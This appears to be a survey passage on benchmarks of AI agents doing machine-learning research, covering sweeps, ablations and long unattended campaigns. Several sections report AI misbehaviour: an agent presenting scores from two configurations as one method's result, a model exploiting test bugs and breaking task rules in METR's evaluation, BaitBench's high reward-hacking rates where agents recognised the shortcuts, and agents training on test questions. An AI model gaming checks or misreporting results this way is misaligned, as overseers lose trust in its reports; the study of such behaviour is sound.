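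At launch, how agents compared with the experts depended heavily on the time allowed. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the best agent. Agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than people but gained less from additional hours. Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with METR's Neev Parikh, puts the leading models of the time between the 10th and 40th percentile of the experts over eight hours. Running an agent several times and keeping the best result helped considerably.

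RE-Bench's launch results are now out of date. *RE-Bench*, a page from Stanford's AIMS Lab, lists pass rates calculated from METR's published run logs. o1-preview passed 1% of its runs, GPT-5 38%, Claude Opus 4.5 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 97%. The page doesn't give the score needed to pass, so readers can't convert these rates into the launch scores. The pass mark is probably high, since o1-preview was among the best models at launch and almost never reached it. With Claude Opus 4.6 at 97%, the benchmark has little room left to distinguish newer models.

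The scaling-law experiment is the environment closest to a sweep. The participant may train only small models and must predict which configuration would do best with a far larger computing budget and what loss it would reach. The usual approach is to sweep model sizes at several small budgets, find the best size at each and extend the trend. Suppose the best sizes are 1, 2 and 4 million parameters at budgets of 1, 4 and 16 units. The best size then grows with the square root of the budget, which gives 40 million parameters at 1,600 units. If noise in the small runs shifted the estimated exponent from 0.5 to 0.55, the prediction would be 50 million.

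A keep-or-revert loop is little help here because the participant can't train the large model to see whether the answer is right. The result depends on which small runs the participant chooses and how carefully they fit the curve. Researchers often run sweeps for the same purpose, tuning small models to decide how to train a large one. The high overall pass rates suggest that recent agents can do this kind of work, though seven environments are too few to say much about sweeps in general.

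### Medals on MLE-bench

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The agent gets the task and the data and submits a file of predictions. Kaggle does not release its test answers, so OpenAI's scripts split the public training data into new training and test sets. They then compare the agent's score with the original human leaderboard. The medal thresholds depend on how many teams took part:

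| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams plus 0.2% of the field |

In the launch paper, *MLE-bench*, the best set-up combined o1-preview with AIDE, a program that searches through successive versions of a script, and won at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of competitions. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result since then on all 75 tasks, excluding agents that used feedback from the test set. Its system won medals in 53 competitions (70.7%) in the standard 24 hours, level with an earlier system built on Claude Opus 4.7, and in 57 (76.0%) when given 48 hours. The team ran the system only once at each time limit, so part of that gain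 may be luck.

*MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lists a still higher score on its official leaderboard, 77.8% for a system called Disarray, but flags it because the system's developers acknowledged using leaked test labels. The maintainers know of four tasks in which a file or data column reveals the answers or makes a near-perfect score trivial. Four tasks are worth at most 5.3 points, so known leaks explain little of the rise from 16.9%. An agent can also benefit from a leak without looking for one. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, one column names the giver if known, which reveals the outcome. Any model trained on all the available columns would learn from that leak.

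Medal counts are a coarse measure of an agent's performance. *MLE-World* (2026) gives the example of a task on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, where 150 human teams had a perfect score of 1.0, so an agent that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. In the same study, which covered 17 tasks with three runs each, one search method won six gold medals and another won three. But the first method's average percentile, the share of human entries it beat, was 10.4 points lower, partly because it failed to submit a valid solution more often. Several recent papers therefore report percentiles as well as medals.

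#### How much of the result is tuning

An agent's chance of winning a medal can depend largely on decisions made before any tuning. Chen and colleagues measured this on the benchmark's 22 easiest tasks. Their system studies the data and searches the literature before writing a complete solution. That first solution won a medal in 57.6% of runs, and the rate rose to 66.7% after five evaluated solutions. A plain coding loop with the same language models started at 12.1% and reached 30.3% after five solutions, still below the first system's starting rate.

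Changing the rule for choosing which earlier solution to build on also makes little difference. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested four such rules with one open-weight model, GLM 5.2. One rule always continued from the latest solution, another from the best, a third balanced good solutions against little-explored ones, and the last started afresh every time. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6. Letting the model run commands and inspect the data itself helped far more than any of these rules.

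MLE-bench is good evidence that agents can build a working training pipeline and improve it, which an unattended sweep requires. It does not measure tuning separately, because a better choice of model can hide poor tuning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, OpenAI acknowledged that the tasks have clearly defined problems, clean datasets and straightforward metrics. This limits the benchmark as a measure of research ability, but many routine sweeps have the same features.

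*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports a medal in at least one of three runs on 54 of the 75 tasks (72.0%), but the system found a medal-winning solution within four hours on only 35 of them. Chen and colleagues list its average medal rate over single runs as 70.2%, which is almost as high, so when the system wins a medal on a task once, it nearly always does so again. Most of its remaining failures are on tasks it cannot yet do.

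### Picking the wrong winner

An agent that has produced many solutions must choose one to submit, and it can only compare them on validation data. The best one on validation data may not be the best on the test. If $V(h_k)$ and $T(h_k)$ are the validation and test scores of solution $h_k$, the loss from choosing badly is

$$\text{selection gap} = \max_k T(h_k) - T(h_{k^*}), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_k V(h_k)$$

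Suppose one solution scores 0.90 on validation and 0.86 on the test, while another scores 0.89 and 0.88. An agent that selects by validation score submits the first, and its test score is 0.02 lower than the second would have earned. The same problem can arise in any sweep that reports its best trial.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Toledo and colleagues in which choosing by test score would have raised medal rates by 9 to 13 points. Many people read this as overfitting to the validation set, a worry a researcher also raised with Karpathy. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains how this could happen. Each time the agent checks its validation score, it can adapt a little more to the validation examples.

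Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested a different explanation, that unreliable validation scores mislead the agent. An agent usually writes its own validation code and may split the data differently for each solution. A lucky split or a scoring bug can then make a poor solution look best, and the agent builds later solutions on it. In one case, a bug gave a perfect validation score however the data was split.

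One system fixes the data splits before the search begins. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data, a separate program scores their solutions on another 10%, and the system uses the final 10% to choose which solution to submit. The agents never see the labels in the last two parts. On 30 tasks, the average percentile rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. Without the fixed splits, it stayed between 56 and 57.

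The chosen solution still scored about four percentile points below the best solution on the test. When the winner was chosen on the 10% of the data used by the search, test results kept improving as the search went on, and choosing on the unseen 10% made little difference. If the search had been memorising its 10%, those test results should have worsened. Inconsistent scoring therefore looks like the main cause of the earlier decline, at least for searches of this length.

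Brilliantov and colleagues similarly found that when the agent started afresh for each solution, the one it chose scored 6.8 percentile points below the best available. When it worked in one continuous session, the gap was 1.9 points, presumably because it reused its own validation code. On a subset of 14 tasks, the solutions chosen by the single-session agent won medals in 55.7% of runs, compared with 60.4% for its best solutions on the test. Even a perfect agent could not close this gap completely, because choosing by test score also favors solutions that scored well by luck.

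For a sweep, the remedy is simple. A person sets the data split and the scoring code before the first trial and keeps both out of the agent's reach. Karpathy's script already does the first part by computing val_bpb in a separate file. Seed noise remains, and running more trials makes a false winner more likely.

### Better settings and better methods

In MLGym, a 2025 benchmark by Nathani and colleagues, agents try to improve on supplied baselines in 13 machine-learning tasks. The frontier models of the time often succeeded, usually by finding better hyperparameters, but they did not produce new algorithms or architectures that brought substantial gains. These results were encouraging for routine sweeps, though disappointing for automated discovery.

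*FML-BENCH* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2025) scores agents on five metrics, one of which is the share of their changes that are algorithmic, such as a new loss function, rather than engineering, which includes hyperparameter tuning. An agent that only ran sweeps would score low on this metric however well it ran them, so a low score is no reason to avoid using agents for sweeps. Across the benchmark's eight research problems, agents that tried a wide range of ideas improved more than agents that kept refining one.

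#### ResearchGym

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is a much harder test, built from the code of five papers that had won recognition at 2025 conferences. It removes each paper's new method but keeps the datasets, scoring scripts and baselines. An agent based on GPT-5 had 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model use to find a better method, with three runs per task.

The agent beat the strongest supplied baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The winning run's task was to explain a model's predictions on time series. The agent scored 0.589 on one metric, above the baseline's 0.448 and the withheld method's 0.463. On the second metric it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The run counts as a win because the agent's average across the two metrics, each measured relative to the withheld method, was 11.5% above the baseline's.

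ResearchGym divides the agent's score by that of the withheld method, which can make a failure look like a near miss. On a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the agent's best accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 86.75% for the baseline and 88.0% for the withheld method. This result scores 0.91 on ResearchGym's scale, but about −5 on a scale like RE-Bench's, with the baseline at 0 and the withheld method at 1. The second scale is more informative for a sweep because it shows whether the agent improved on the baseline.

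Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. They gave it a short description of the withheld method, without code or settings. The average score on their scale rose from 0.39 to 0.53, but even with the right idea the agent usually ended below the baseline. On the replay task, where a model learns partly from generated examples of past behaviour, the generator never produced any examples. Such failures in execution are also a problem for routine work, since a sweep is nearly all execution.

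Two slightly newer agents were still unreliable with 24 hours and $20 for each task. Codex, OpenAI's agent program, averaged 0.62 on the same scale with GPT-5.2-Codex. Claude Code averaged 0.24 with Claude Opus 4.5, mainly because it had no valid result on three of the five tasks. Neither agent matched the withheld method on any task. For routine work, the missing results are a greater concern than the failure to match those methods, because a sweep needs valid scores rather than a new method.

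GPT-5 is well over a year old, and execution has improved quickly since its release, with RE-Bench pass rates rising from 38% to 97%. The 1-in-15 figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the current success rate.

### Expensive runs and parallel jobs

Garikaparthi and colleagues read more than 35 complete runs and listed the habits that wasted the most time. One was launching compute-intensive training before checking that the code was correct. In one run, a counter showed at every checkpoint that the generator had produced zero examples, but the agent predicted that returns "should improve substantially" and kept training. It finished with an average return of 71, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. A one-minute test of whether the generator produced anything would have caught the fault.

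The agent scored lower when it could run experiments in parallel, although parallel runs should suit a sweep well. The team gave it a tool for launching several jobs at once and checking on them later. Its average score across the five tasks was 0.13 with the tool, compared with 0.39 without it. In one run, the agent started three jobs, mistook their still-empty logs for a sign of failure, and cancelled all three after 52 minutes.

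A Claude Code agent waited more than eight hours on a training run that had crashed. The log file had stopped growing at 10,682 bytes. The agent checked it at least six times and noticed that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the output was probably buffered. Agents also changed several factors at once or altered the evaluation between trials, which leaves a sweep or an ablation without a valid comparison.

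The agents' performance usually levelled off after about nine hours. When the best run on each task was given another 12 hours and $10, the agents spent most of the extra time and money on retries.

An ordinary program can do much of this work. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system, a scheduler assigns one GPU to each of eight agents, collects their scores and hands out the next job whenever one finishes. After 24 hours the system reached an average percentile of 71.8, compared with 56.8 with one GPU. Most of the lasting benefit came from sharing results. Eight agents that each started from scratch, learning nothing from earlier trials as in random search, reached only 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly more than the 63.5 of a single GPU with a shared history.

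Letting agents coordinate among themselves has worked less well, even with a model from 2026. Brilliantov and colleagues ran three GLM 5.2 sessions in parallel and got a medal rate of 52.4%, compared with 55.7% for a single session, a difference within the noise. When the three sessions could message one another, the rate fell to 33.3%. They shared a single GPU, so competition for hardware may explain part of the drop. A sweep rarely needs this communication, because its trials are separate jobs that a scheduler can start, time out and restart.

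### Good scores from unsound comparisons

All these benchmarks reward the best score, but a high score can be misleading. In one ResearchGym run, Claude Code had to match images to texts in both directions. One configuration scored 79.0% from image to text and 0.1% from text to image. A second configuration showed the reverse pattern, scoring 79.26% from text to image. The agent reported the two high scores as the results of a single method. Both were real measurements, but no model had achieved both. The benchmark's designers discovered this only by checking the run, and they threw out the result.

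How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a result. In 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or broke the rules of a task. Its time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if it counts as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, if METR discards those runs. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

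BaitBench, the test by Prasad and colleagues described earlier, measures how often agents take a shortcut that lies in the data and not in the scoring code. In its first task, the one with repeated people or devices, the value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

A model can legitimately learn $\beta^{\top}x$ from the features $x$. The offset $b_e$ is specific to one person or device $e$. An agent can get it only by averaging that entity's past values, which doesn't help with the new entities in the hidden test. In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of public test rows with the same answers. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so no real gain over 50% is possible.

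Seven agents each faced 180 versions, covering three tasks, three dataset sizes and two prompts, with ten repetitions. The share of submissions that the language-model judges labelled as reward hacking, meaning a high score that misses the purpose of the task, varied widely around the overall 57.1%:

| | Share judged as reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Repeated entities | 82.5% |
| Near-copies | 72.5% |
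| Coin-flip labels | 16.3% |
| 100 rows of data | 70.7% |
| 100,000 rows of data | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because more than half of its runs logged no experiments. Among the runs that logged any, the rate was 46.8%.

The label "cheating" is debatable for some of these runs. Averaging past values for each device is standard practice when the same devices will appear again, and the basic prompt asked only for the lowest error on the public test. Its sample log also listed a group average among the experiments an agent might try. But the second prompt warned against exploiting overlap and duplicates, and the cheating rate was still 54.0%. GPT-5.4 mostly followed the warning, and its rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by eight. Six of the seven agents also showed in most of their flagged runs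 that they had recognised the shortcut. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made almost no difference. The rate was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it.

On the tasks scored by prediction error, the error of a typical flagged solution rose by 1.005 on the hidden test data, compared with 0.012 for the others. The judges had seen these scores, so the scores are not an independent check on the labels, but they do show how much worse the flagged solutions performed than their public scores indicated.

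Ordinary sweeps seem to give agents less reason to cheat. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran Karpathy's original loop with five agents and saw no cheating, even after they added pressure and set impossible targets, though they tried only a few runs. In that loop, an agent can always make another small legitimate change, and it has to log every experiment. They also removed the explicit prohibitions from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a language model to do well on a given test. Agents then cheated in four of five runs, in several cases by training on the test questions.

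## Tests of how well agents design and run ablations

A sweep aims for a better score, so an agent can tell after each trial whether it is making progress. An ablation's score doesn't show whether the agent removed the right thing, and it can look plausible either way. If val_bpb gets worse by 0.002 after an agent removes part of a model, the part may have been useful, or the agent may have removed something else along with it. If val_bpb stays the same, the part may be useless, or the edit may not have changed the code that runs.

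### What makes an ablation valid

The two versions of the model should differ in only one part. This is hard because removing a part often also changes the model's size or speed, as in the earlier example of the attention windows. With a fixed time limit, the ablation measures the total effect of the windows, including the change in speed, while a fixed number of steps limits the measurement to how well the model learns from each step. Either can be the right choice, but the agent has to know which one fits the question.

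The difference must also stand out from seed noise. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed with the part and again without it:

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ is the smallest effect worth detecting. With this many runs, a test at the usual 5% significance level detects a true effect of size $\delta$ about 80% of the time. If $\sigma$ is 0.001 bits per byte, detecting an effect of 0.001 takes 16 runs of each version, and detecting 0.0005 takes 64.

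Finally, the researcher should retune the model after the removal, because the old settings suited the complete version. Suppose a model scores 0.980 with a normalisation layer and 1.000 without it, where lower is better. If halving the learning rate brings the model without the layer to 0.985, most of the layer's apparent 0.020 benefit came from a learning rate that no longer suited the smaller model. The complete model should get the same number of tuning trials, or the comparison will favour the version that got more.

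Meeting these conditions takes many more runs, and an agent that skips the extra runs gets a table that looks the same. Testing four parts of a model with one run per version, including the full model, takes five runs, or 25 minutes on Karpathy's script. With 20 tuning trials and 16 seeds for each of the five versions, it takes 180 runs, or 15 hours.

### Two parts that cover for each other

Even a careful ablation can mislead if it removes only one part at a time. Suppose a training script has two safeguards against instability early in training. Warm-up raises the learning rate gradually, and clipping limits the size of any single adjustment to the parameters. These are invented val_bpb scores for all four combinations:

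| | With warm-up | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| With clipping | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| Without clipping | 0.981 | 1.010 |

The usual ablation starts from the complete script and removes one safeguard at a time. Removing either of the two safeguards worsens the result by 0.001, so both look useless. But removing both worsens it by 0.030, because either one is enough to keep training stable. The usual ablation misses this effect because it never tests the script with both safeguards removed.

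The fourth cell of the table reveals this. Statisticians call such a dependence an interaction, and in a two-by-two design they measure it like this:

$$I = y_{\text{both}} - y_{\text{clipping only}} - y_{\text{warm-up only}} + y_{\text{neither}}$$

In the example, $I = 0.980 - 0.981 - 0.981 + 1.010 = 0.028$. If the two effects added up, $I$ would be zero. Because the estimate combines the noise of four cells, detecting an interaction of a given size takes twice as many runs per cell as detecting a simple difference of that size.

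A keep-or-revert loop that deletes unneeded code would avoid the loss but could still draw the wrong conclusion. If it removes warm-up first, it then finds that clipping makes a difference of 0.029 and keeps it. If it removes clipping first, it keeps warm-up instead. The script works either way, but the agent logs the whole benefit as coming from the one safeguard it kept.

Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical. With six parts, removing one at a time takes seven configurations, including the intact system. Removing every pair as well brings the total to 22, and testing every combination takes 64. A smaller check is to remove all the apparently useless parts together, which adds one configuration to the original seven. If the score collapses, some of those parts had the same function, so removing only one of them had little effect.

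Options in real code often interact. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured every combination of four or six options in small data-analysis programs. In a document-search program, one option recorded only whether a word occurs in a document, not how often. Turning it on raised search quality from 0.384 to 0.544 when a second option, which reduces the weight of repeated words, was off, but lowered it from 0.629 to 0.544 when the second option was on. On 20 of 30 datasets, at least one option helped in some combinations and hurt in others, with both effects larger than 5% of the range of scores.

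Ning and colleagues also tested whether an agent that finds the best configuration knows why it is best. DeepSeek V4 Flash saw the scores of two of the 16 combinations, could measure eight more, and had to predict the rest. It picked the best combination in seven of 18 runs, but predicted every option's effect to within 10% of the score range in only one. A successful sweep is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what each setting does. In a later test on 12 datasets, the same model wrote out its own predictions, and on 11 datasets it beat a standard statistical model given the same measurements. The agent could also read the program's code, which may explain its advantage.

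Research papers often present ablations in a way that hides interactions between components. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a draft table in which the baseline scores 61.2. Adding module A raises the score to 66.2, then adding B raises it to 67.2 and adding C to 67.7. The draft is meant to show that A contributes most, but no row tests B or C without A, so B alone might also have reached 66. The agent must read the table, configurations and logs, then write the paragraph describing the result. In another task, the agent receives 150 experiment logs and must identify which ablations are missing and judge whether their absence amounts to cherry-picking.

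### Planning ablations on paper

Most tests have covered only how agents plan ablations. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) has two tasks. The author task uses 83 papers, each cut off after the method section. The model proposes up to five ablations, and its score depends on how many of the paper's own ablations are among them. The reviewer task uses 350 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The model reads the whole paper and proposes two missing ablations, which should match those the human reviewers requested.

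Language models also judge the matches. On the author task, a proposal counts as a match if it targets the same part of the method and makes a similar change. In the current version of the benchmark, three models vote, and each gets the proposals in a different order to keep position from biasing the result. Their agreement with human annotators is 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

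The best model in July 2025 found 29% of the original ablations, averaged over the two tasks. Abramovich and Chechik report that a newer model, GPT-5.4, found 45%, with 52% on the author task and 37% on the reviewer task. Ten doctoral students also tried the author task on one paper each. They had an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. F1 combines the share of original ablations found with the share of proposals that were correct. The students' proposals were correct 1.8 times as often. Part of that lead may be because the models tend to propose a fixed number of ablations, regardless of how many the paper needs.

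Abramovich and Chechik examined 105 proposals from GPT-5.4. Of these, 58 matched an ablation in the original paper, seven others were valuable, and 40 were neither. This suggests that low scores are mostly not due to good ideas that the original researchers did not try. Models were better at proposing parts to remove than sensible replacements for them. When asked for replacements, they often suggested varying a hyperparameter instead, which made their plans more like sweeps.

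A single prompt did better than an agent that could open files and run commands, but this now holds only for some models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, scored 0.31 with a single prompt and 0.17 as an agent, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.35 both ways. The single prompt already contained the paper's text and the task involved no experiments, so the agent had little to gain from its tools. The result doesn't show that agents are worse at ablations when they can run code.

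#### When language models grade the plans

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ABGEN*, made the task easier by naming the part to ablate. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples from 807 papers on language processing. Experts rewrote each paper as a summary of its background, method and main experiment, leaving out the ablations. The model then had to describe an experiment that would measure what the named part contributes. Experts scored the designs from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

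| | Importance | Faithfulness to the paper's set-up | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, the best model | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 |

The gap is widest for faithfulness, which requires that the design not contradict the main experiment. An ablation that uses a different dataset or training procedure changes more than one thing, so faithfulness is the criterion closest to the first condition for validity. Other common faults were removing only part of the named component and describing steps too vaguely to reproduce.

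Automatic grading largely missed these differences. GPT-4.1-mini gave all 18 models an overall score between 4.65 and 4.96, while the human averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11. The human experts scored Llama-3.3-70B lowest, but GPT-4.1-mini still gave it 4.66. Zhao and colleagues then tried 14 models as graders, and on individual designs the best had a correlation of only 0.31 with the overall human scores. Checking a proposal against a known list, as in AblationBench, seems much easier for a language model than judging whether a design is sound.

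Experts wrote up to 50 words of feedback on each of 20 failed designs by GPT-4o, and the average soundness score rose from 2.0 to 4.6 after the model revised them. Some of that gain would probably have come from any second attempt, because the team had selected designs that scored badly.

Newer models appear to plan ablations better than they choose baselines. *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (Liu, Wu et al., 2026) asked models for complete experimental plans based on 300 papers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 3.99 out of 5 for ablations but 2.27 for baselines, and GPT-5.2 scored 3.60 and 2.15. With web search, GPT-5.2's ablation score fell to 2.93. GPT-5.2 also judged the plans, and the results from *ABGEN* are a reason to treat the exact scores with caution.

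### Where experimental design breaks down

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests what a written plan cannot show, which is how an agent acts with a limited budget and noisy results. The test uses a simulated world where the true answer is known. The agent sees a set of variables with meaningless names and has to find which of them directly affect an outcome. It can use its budget on observations or on experiments that set chosen variables to fixed values. A controlled experiment changes one variable and holds the others fixed, much as a valid ablation removes one part and leaves the rest unchanged.

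The study covers 3,802 runs with 13 models and attributes 94.5% of errors to experimental design rather than interpretation of the results. The scoring rule favours that conclusion because it assigns each error to the earliest step that went wrong, but a more direct test also supports it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received data from controlled experiments, it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With data from experiments in which other variables also changed, it did so in nine. It could have obtained better data in both conditions. In another test, the researchers showed the same model the true network of causes and asked only for the size of each effect. It ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts.

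Increasing the budget 125-fold raised the share of exactly correct answers from 17% to 78% but hardly changed how the agent experimented. Only 15% of runs with the larger budget included a controlled experiment. With the small budget, 90% of errors concerned variables the agent had never tested, while with the large one, 81% concerned variables it had tested without holding the others fixed. An agent with more GPU time might likewise ablate more parts of a model without making any valid comparisons.

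Two changes led agents to run controlled experiments more often. One was a cap on how much data an agent could buy at once, which raised the share of runs with a controlled experiment from 22% to 73% and the share of correct answers from 21% to 64%. The best cap was seven samples, close to the 6.58 given by the statistical power formula for these tasks. The cap in effect set the sample size for the agent, and presumably stopped it from spending its budget on a few oversized experiments.

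The other was a five-step procedure written in the prompt. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment now ran 2.7 to 4.5 per attempt, and their accuracy reached 87%, 73% and 40%. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, reached 100%. Two other models that also did so reached only 60% and 53%, so controlled experiments alone do not guarantee a good result.

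Four basic statistical tools also helped. With them, the agent did better on the smallest budget than it had without tools on the largest. It still rarely ran controlled experiments, but it got more out of observations that used little of the budget. More advanced tools for checking causal conclusions made no difference.

Liu, Peng and colleagues wrote an ordinary program that follows a sound procedure every time. It screens the variables, runs one controlled experiment on each and applies a standard significance test. At the default budget, it found the exact answer in 299 of 300 trials. Real ablations also require identifying the parts and editing the code, which such a program can't do. But once an agent has listed the parts, a script can set the number of seeds, schedule the combinations and compute the effects.

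### Agents that run the ablations

Few studies have tested agents on both planning and carrying out ablations. In the most direct test, *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) built an agent for three code repositories used to predict how cells respond to genetic changes. The agent first reproduces the published baseline. For each ablation, it then makes a separate copy of the original code, changes one component, trains the model and records the score, so edits for one experiment can't affect another. A simple algorithm chooses what to test next, favouring kinds of ablation that have had large effects or few trials so far.

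Xia and colleagues' agent completed 92% of the ablation tasks without help. Six human experts, limited to two hours per task and five debugging attempts, completed 80%, and a general-purpose coding agent completed 46%. Xia and colleagues' agent also identified 14 of the 15 components (93.3%) that the experts had agreed were most important, five from each repository. With the much weaker GPT-4o-mini in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, it still identified 86.7%. Much of the success therefore seems to come from the program around the model. When they replaced the selection algorithm with random choice, the share identified fell to 53.3%.

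These results show that an agent can do the mechanical work, at least in repositories for which its designers have prepared background knowledge. They are weaker evidence that its ablations are valid, because a task counts as a success if it finishes without human intervention. The study also measures a component's importance by removing that component alone, so two components that compensate for each other would both rank low. A component's apparent importance can also depend on the metric. Removing one component of a model called GEARS raised its squared prediction error by 89.7% but lowered the correlation between predicted and true values by only 0.012. An agent that reported only the correlation could have called the component unimportant.

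*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, gave agents a research question from a published study but withheld the study's experimental design and conclusions. Even the best agent scored below 50 out of 100 for recovering the published findings. Most failures came from poor planning or from conclusions that did not follow from the results, rather than from the code, so here too running experiments was not the main difficulty. The agents used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so newer models may do better.

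*EvoCast* (2026) describes an agent for forecasting research that ablates its baseline before looking for improvements. Every ablation goes through the same validation and scoring as a proposed new model. The agent uses the results to decide which parts to keep, which to replace and which remain uncertain. If an ablated version crashes, the system records an engineering failure and draws no conclusion about the part, because an agent could otherwise easily mistake a broken edit for proof that the part was essential.

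## Reports from long unattended campaigns

Agents have run experiments unattended for days at a time, in campaigns of a few dozen to 10,469 trials. Most reports on these campaigns compare the final score with the starting one. If both scores are sound, the comparison shows that the agent kept a search going without help and ended with something better, but not that the search needed an agent. Few campaigns include the control arm needed to show that, which is a second search with the same starting point and computing time but a different method, such as TPE.

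### Karpathy's two-day run

In March 2026, Karpathy left an agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

The changes Karpathy described on X were mostly tuning and corrections, and none was a new technique. The agent added a missing multiplier to the attention layers and applied regularisation, which discourages overfitting, to a part of the model that had none. It also retuned the attention windows, the optimizer and the starting values of the parameters. Karpathy said some of the changes fixed his own oversights. An AutoML algorithm could have found the better optimizer settings, but not the missing multiplier.

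The transfer to a larger model is the most informative part of the report. An edit can beat the current best on the small model because of a lucky seed, or because it suits that model's size and time limit. If 2% of useless edits did so by luck, 700 trials would produce about 14 false improvements, not far short of the 20 that the agent found. A collection of lucky edits would be very unlikely to make a different model train 11% faster. But the transfer tested the 20 changes together, so it can't show how many of them mattered, and five of them could have produced the whole speedup.

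Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML. He replied that older methods for searching over model designs were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can use the internet. His run can't settle the argument, because nobody ran an AutoML algorithm for the same two days. Ferreira and colleagues later compared the two approaches on Karpathy's public script, and the AutoML algorithm TPE tied with the best code-editing agent.

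Kahn also reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the same loop overnight on company data and got a 19% gain from 37 experiments. An ordinary sweep can produce a gain of that size if nobody has tuned the starting model properly. People whose agents find nothing overnight have less reason to post about it, so the published gains are probably larger than typical.

### A campaign with control arms

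*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* includes control arms alongside its main runs, which had 1,197 trials on three training tasks. People neither chose trials nor repaired failed ones during the search. Only 45 trials improved on the best result so far, while 592 were valid but no better and 560 crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. The results are good evidence of persistence, because the search kept making progress even though nearly half of its trials produced no valid score.

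All three starting recipes improved. On Parameter Golf, where a model must fit into 16 megabytes and train in ten minutes on eight GPUs, validation bits per byte (val_bpb) fell from 1.0810 to 1.0722. The time to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy fell from 26.4 to 25.1 seconds. The largest gain was on a small language model, whose score on a set of language tasks rose 39%, from 0.162 to 0.224. Some of that gain came from faster training. One agent replaced a slow piece of code in the attention layers, and later agents used the saved time to train on more text. The starting score of 0.162 comes from a single run, so noise in that score affects the 39% figure.

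The control arms use Parameter Golf, with 200 trials each:

| | Final val_bpb | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten specialist agents | 1.0731 | 0.0079 |
| Ten identical agents | 1.0745 | 0.0065 |
| One agent | 1.0754 | 0.0056 |
| No access to the record of earlier trials | 1.0774 | 0.0036 |

Without the record, the agents improved less than half as much as the specialists. Qwen3-32B also did worse on the 30 repositories when it couldn't see the results of its attempts. The advantage of specialists over identical agents is much less certain, because each arm ran only once. Using ten agents mainly saved time. At the measured rates, one agent needs about 88 hours for 200 trials, while ten specialists need 11.

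No arm used a standard AutoML algorithm, so the controls help in deciding how to organise a group of agents but not whether to use agents at all. The agents applied and combined known techniques, and about 13% of their trials came from work on the model's architecture.

### Records for training small models

Public speed records allow a different comparison because they show how far people got on the same problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed validation loss of 3.28 on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

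Most of that progress came from existing ideas. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training about 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques another 3.0 times, and ideas invented for the speedrun another 1.6 times, for a combined speedup of about 32 times. Simple and moderately difficult changes together made training about 21 times faster, and deep ideas made it only about 1.5 times faster again. One person judged which category each idea belonged to, with help from Claude Code. The factors also measure only speed on this task, and one of the deep ideas, an optimizer called Muon, is now used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

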